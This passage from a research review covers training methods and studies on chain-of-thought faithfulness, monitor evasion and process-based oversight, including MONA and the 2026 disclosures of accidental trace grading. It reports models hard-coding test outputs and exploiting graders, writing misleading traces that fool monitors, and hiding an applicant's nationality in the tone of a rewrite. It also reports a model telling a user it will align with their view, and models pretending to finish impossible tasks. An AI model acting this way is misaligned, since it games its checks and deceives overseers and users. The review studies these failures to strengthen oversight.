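After Jia and colleagues' training, the model can again attend to the prompt when it answers. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also prevents this when the model is in use. It first fine-tunes the model on four kinds of example: ordinary solutions, the same question with a different trace and the answer that trace leads to, the same trace with a misleading cue in the question, and the trace with no question. For the last three kinds, only the answer counts toward the loss. Training on the different traces resembles interchange intervention training, but with written steps in place of hidden states.

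This improved overall faithfulness scores by an average of 37% over the strongest competing method across three models and four benchmarks, with competitive accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states at the trace positions still carry information from the question. Deleting the question before the model answers would remove that information, but this gave lower accuracy and faithfulness than masking. They also warn that forcing the text alone to determine the answer from the start may produce traces that simply state the answer.

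*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) is stricter, training the model to predict the answer from only a trace of limited length. This training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across question-answering tasks, the restricted models came within about 3 to 4 percentage points of unrestricted ones, and corrupting the trace hurt their predictions more. The trace is a true bottleneck, but its wording could still carry information that a reader would miss, like the concept scores that leaked a bird's species. To discourage this, the study relies on a penalty for straying from the pretrained model's language and on the general tendencies of gradient training.

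### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Jia and colleagues ask whether the answer depends on the text, while Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ask whether a reader of the text can predict what the model will do. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and record the model's trace and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads both and predicts how the original model would answer without the cue. Training rewards traces that lead to correct predictions. When a trace leads to a wrong prediction, the original model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and the new trace is used for training if the simulator then predicts correctly.

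In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable and suggests that it was not. Before training, the model never mentions the suggestion in its trace. After training, the model argues that the answer should be yes, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no.

On a logic dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts summarise such results with the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of unaffected answers correctly recognised, and this score typically rose by about 35 points. The training increased disclosure but did not aim to make the model ignore cues, and in large models cues changed answers about as often as before. The result on DAPO-Math was similar.

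The improvement was much smaller in other tests. When another model generated varied changes to the question in place of cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from the answers and not from the traces. Training on cues did not transfer to these varied changes. For cues that argued against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argued for one. Hase and Potts also tried putting the cue only in the question for which the simulator had to predict the model's answer. The model then had to guess which cue to discuss, so this training works less well when the model can't tell which influences it should explain.

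### Rewarding information about the output

Another group of objectives rewards traces that carry information about the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from its trace. They reward I(A; C | P), the information that the trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. To estimate it, they sample several traces for the same prompt and compare

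log p(A | P, C) − log [average of p(A | P, C′) over all the sampled traces C′].

Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 90% after its own trace and 10% after each of the others. The average is 30%, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero.

Anwar and colleagues prove that this information is necessary for a trace to help a monitor, but not sufficient. If Y is the property that the monitor looks for, then

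I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | Y, P).

All the information could be in the last term. A trace might reveal which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats. The information can also be high when the trace only repeats or justifies an output, so a high value does not establish that the trace contributed to the reasoning.

They tested the reward on three tasks where a model could cheat: passing visible tests in Python, solving mathematics problems where any negative number counted as correct, and translating theorems into the formal language Lean, where an empty statement could pass. In some runs, the model also earned a reward when a monitor judged its trace honest.

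| Reward | Python: monitor accuracy | Python: cheating | Maths: monitor accuracy | Maths: cheating | Lean: monitor accuracy | Lean: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92% | 96% | 32% | 99% | 16% | 85% |
| Task and monitor | 28% | 72% | 6% | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| Task, monitor and information | 89% | 12% | 94% | 1% | 51% | 26% |

In mathematics and Lean, traces became misleading even without a reward for fooling the monitor. The mathematics model wrote plausible steps, some of them correct, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The information reward made the monitor much more accurate and also reduced cheating, which Jia and colleagues' interventions did not do in code repair. In Lean, 53% of the traces came to contain the complete output, often as a draft. Removing copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy, so copying does not explain the gains.

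The reward has a serious gap. It uses the model being trained to measure how informative a trace is, so text that only this model can interpret scores as well as plain English. In a stress test that rewarded misleading the monitor, the run with the highest information score produced traces that the monitor could not read, although that model also did badly on its task.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), turns the information objective into a separate training stage with no task reward or monitor. This stage concentrates on the least informative traces and penalises the model if the same trace starts to lead to different outputs. The penalty discourages the model from giving traces new private meanings, but it would also preserve any that the original model already had.

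The follow-up distinguishes two ways monitoring can improve: revelation, where the model behaves as before but its trace exposes the strategy, and replacement, where both the trace and the behaviour change. Starting from a Python model that hid its cheating, the new training reduced cheating from 86% to 27%, and the monitor detected 37% of the remaining cases, up from 1%. In a control that rewarded only longer traces, the monitor detected 4%. Swapping traces between the old and new models showed that most of the gain in correct programs came from the new traces, which the old model could also turn into correct code. The improvement was therefore mainly replacement, with some revelation in the cases where the model still cheated.

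### Dependence and meaning

A model's answer can depend on its written steps even if those steps don't mean what they appear to mean. If a model wrote every number 10 too high, like Levy and colleagues' program, it would write 58 and 370 for 12 × 34, subtract 10 from each, and answer 408. Changing the 58 to 68 would raise the answer by 10, just as a reader would expect, so a test that measured only the size of the change would miss the offset. The reader would notice it only by adding 58 and 370 and getting 428 instead of 408.

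A trace can also omit steps that the model carries out. Levy and colleagues describe a variant of their program that writes only every second number in its sequence and recomputes the missing ones each time. The numbers it does write are correct and have their ordinary meaning.

Of Jia and colleagues' main measures (the entropy and the two gradient shares), only the entropy, which measures sufficiency, uses an outside reader. A coded trace would probably fail it, but a trace that gives a false derivation and then states the answer would pass. The code-repair traces are a milder case of misleading text. In the printed example, the lookup table appears in three models' traces, each time described as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader could see the cheating in the code but not in the sentences around it.

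People may also misjudge which steps in a trace depend on which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether readers can identify the earlier step that a later one depends on. The later step counts as dependent if removing the earlier one changes it. Levy and colleagues report that readers fail to identify these dependencies, even though the text reads as a coherent argument.

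Counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing meaning, because the simulator has to work from the text as written. But a model could choose its answer first and then report the cue's influence accurately, and its trace would still lead to correct predictions. In their follow-up, Anwar and colleagues therefore measured the trace's influence on the output separately from its agreement with the output. They tested influence by cutting traces short and had a language model judge agreement. Both improved on the Python task and on a customer-support task. On safety benchmarks, the traces became more accurate guides to the model's behaviour but gained no measurable influence on it. Fewer partial traces contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then did not carry out.

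## What process-based oversight needs from the model's internals

Approving a model's steps could make it safer for two reasons. The incentive argument is that if people judge each step before they see where it leads, training doesn't reward the model for finding an unforeseen route to a good-looking result. This can hold even if the steps reveal nothing about the model's internal computation. The transparency argument is that approved steps show how the model decides, which fails if the model doesn't actually use those steps.

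### Where the arguments come from

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made both arguments in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Developers of an outcome-based system adjust all its parts to improve one measured result, while developers of a process-based system divide the task into steps that people understand, then supervise each step. For example, a process-based system asked whether iron supplements would help someone might list the relevant studies, check whether each was a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, and summarise those that pass.

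Ought's incentive argument starts from the difficulty of measuring what people want. Developers instead train on measurable proxies, and a capable enough system may find it easier to raise the measurement by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job well. A business adviser trained on profits has this problem, while one trained to imitate decisions that a supervisor considers good before seeing the results has no such measurement to exploit.

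Ought took engineering as its model for transparency. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. But Ought acknowledged that neural networks are always partly outcome-based, because training gives each layer whatever weights make the whole network perform well. One of Ought's examples is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the game. MuZero's developers trained all its components together to increase reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way anyone could interpret. Dividing a task among separate networks therefore lets people see what passes between the networks, but not how each one does its part.

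Uesato and colleagues illustrate the incentive argument with an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction, which may steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect that action's reward, so training doesn't favour actions for changing preferences. The assistant may still take such actions. Unlike most wrong steps in mathematics, manipulation can improve the measured outcome, so the low trace errors on GSM8K are weak evidence about tasks where manipulation is possible.

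When OpenAI announced its results on MATH in 2023, it wrote that process supervision "encourages the model to follow a human-approved process". That claim relies on transparency, because Network B would earn the full reward without following the steps it writes.

### Rewarding a step for what an overseer expects of it

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the incentive argument into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to increase

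rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

the current reward plus all later ones, where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts the future. MONA adjusts it to increase only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

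In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how well they covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight given to passing the tests. If a thorough set and a trivial set both score 0.9, each gets 0.09 for the tests themselves. If the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones, ordinary training without discounting credits the thorough set with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial set with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. MONA credits both sets with only 0.09, so it doesn't push the model toward trivial tests.

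Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training led to easy tests and high measured scores, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to lower measured scores but better programs.

The second experiment is closer to oversight of written reasoning. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did.

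With ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. Yet the monitor rarely gave a penalty, averaging below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. All five runs of each method were consistent with these results.

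The model with ordinary training had hidden nationality in the tone of its text. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewritten text presented her finances favourably when she was Welsh, which meant approval, but stressed how little she had left over when she was English.

The rewritten text was supposed to limit what information reached the decision, but some that should have been kept out still got through. MONA prevented this with the same rewards and without restricting the model's internals, because it no longer rewarded the model for writing text that led to a better decision.

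The experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced a model that hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

For MONA to work, approval of a step must be based on its predicted results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model finish the task and based approval on that model's decision, the model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone. This rules out methods that automatically label steps by how often solutions continued from them succeed.

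MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that returns the expected output for each test. In RLVR on mathematics, the model normally writes its whole trace and answer before it receives any reward, so they count as a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent cheating within it. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but someone has to judge each of them.

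Performance may also suffer, because the model won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they expected developers to be able to detect and correct.

### Better steps or better-looking steps

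Developers often add step rewards to an outcome reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning to pass both back through the whole solution. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this favours a process that looks good and also leads to a high score. This training can therefore still reinforce a harmful strategy that the overseer misses.

Step rewards can improve the steps or only their appearance, depending largely on what the grader can check. In Kim and colleagues' chess experiments, programmed checks made the claims more accurate, while a language model's grades seem to have rewarded a thoughtful style. Penalising bad intentions in a trace can also teach a model to hide them and keep misbehaving, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

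Anwar and colleagues' information objective optimizes the trace without revealing to the model what a monitor looks for. In one experiment, they used it to repair traces that a length penalty had shortened. They had a language model rate each trace for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Both measures come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025).

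On hard science questions, the length penalty lowered the combined score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These ratings measure the content of the text, so they can't show whether the model uses the restored steps. Emmons and colleagues likewise present their measures as a complement to stress tests on models that deliberately evade a monitor.

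### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that graders had seen models' traces during some of their reinforcement learning. These graders are language models that score transcripts, and their scores affect the reward. If a grader sees the trace, training may reward a model for writing acceptable thoughts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed both cases.

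OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT stands for chain of thought) discusses three kinds of evidence that this did little harm:

- Graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
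- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score.
- In separate experiments, pressure on traces did not change the properties that OpenAI examined. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that substantial harm was unlikely. A large effect had been plausible beforehand and would have shown up in these measurements. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused about the risk of deploying the models, and saw a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying.

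The evidence can't exclude small effects. Two graders that don't see the trace might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a 1% difference caused by the trace. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, with a grader that marks it down only there. This would involve 15 in every million trajectories. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which is an arithmetical slip.)

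But if a frontier training run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer suggests it might, those trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens. That might be enough to teach the model to leave such goals out of its trace without changing anything else, so its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI's separate experiments don't rule this out, because a rare admission may disappear faster than the properties those experiments covered.

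Even in this scenario, the trace would probably show when the model was preparing a harmful action, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The reviewer adds that the reassuring conclusion depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which did not share the evidence for some of its claims.

A technical error at Anthropic exposed reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an audit of 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught it. If each input had an 8% chance of containing a trace, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake,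 but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made it too.

One of the post's authors thinks that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that these incidents are the main cause. The author guesses that the models don't distinguish sharply between their traces and their visible answers, so rewards for good-looking answers also shape the traces. If so, hiding the traces from graders isn't enough to protect them from this effect.

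### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's investigation measured the monitorability of the traces, not their faithfulness. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues defend this choice and consider faithfulness unnecessary for most practical purposes. A trace never contains the whole computation, but a monitor looking for cheating needs only the part that reveals the cheating.

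A monitor's score is the share of cheating cases it detects multiplied by the share of honest cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 95% scores 0.86, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Across 13 evaluations, monitors that read only the reasoning trace did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce the score overall, although it dropped temporarily midway through one of them.

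Some of the evaluations test whether a trace shows a valid way to solve a problem. In one problem, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels before decaying. Experts listed three routes to the solution, and a trace passes if it contains any of them and leads to the right answer. Passing shows that the trace contains a valid route, but not that the model used it. Network B's trace would pass a similar test on multiplication, because 48 + 360 is a valid route to 408.

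The usual objection to Guan and colleagues is that such tests measure only the behaviours they include, and one of their own experiments supports this. When they trained a model to avoid three topics in its trace, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline. They see this as a reason to use a broad set of tests and as a hint that narrow pressure may not spread to other behaviour. Both points are reasonable, but pressure on a topic that no test covers would go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that many properties remain untested and that the tests become less informative as models misbehave less often.

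Faithfulness matters more for behaviour outside the tests. If a model needs its trace to plan a complicated deception, there is reason to expect the plan to appear there even when nobody has tested that kind of deception. A trace that merely accompanies the behaviour may stop doing so in a new situation. Guan and colleagues found that their monitor could not detect some cases where models pretended to have completed tasks that were impossible because tools or information were missing. The models probably needed no written reasoning to do this.

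### What an overseer may conclude from approved steps

To rely on the incentive argument, an overseer needs to know about the model's training more than its internals. Someone must have judged the steps without seeing their results, and later rewards must not have flowed back to earlier steps. The overseer can then conclude that training did not reward the model for setting up a result nobody foresaw. The model could still have picked up such a strategy from pretraining, and it may still cheat within a step. The 2026 disclosures also show that developers can be wrong about what their own graders saw.

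To rely on transparency, the overseer needs evidence that the steps affect the decision as a reader would expect on similar tasks. The overseer can get this evidence by changing steps and checking whether the decision changes as predicted. Restricted updates may make a model more likely to pass this test, but they don't replace it. Without the test, approved steps show only that the model can write steps people approve of. A good monitorability score also shows that the trace is a useful warning sign for the behaviours tested.

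Sometimes the overseer doesn't need to know how the model decided. Anyone can check that 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 and 48 + 360 = 408, and these lines show that 12 × 34 = 408 no matter which network wrote them. The overseer of a loan decision does need to know, because every stated reason for rejecting an applicant can be true and the model may still have rejected her because she was English.
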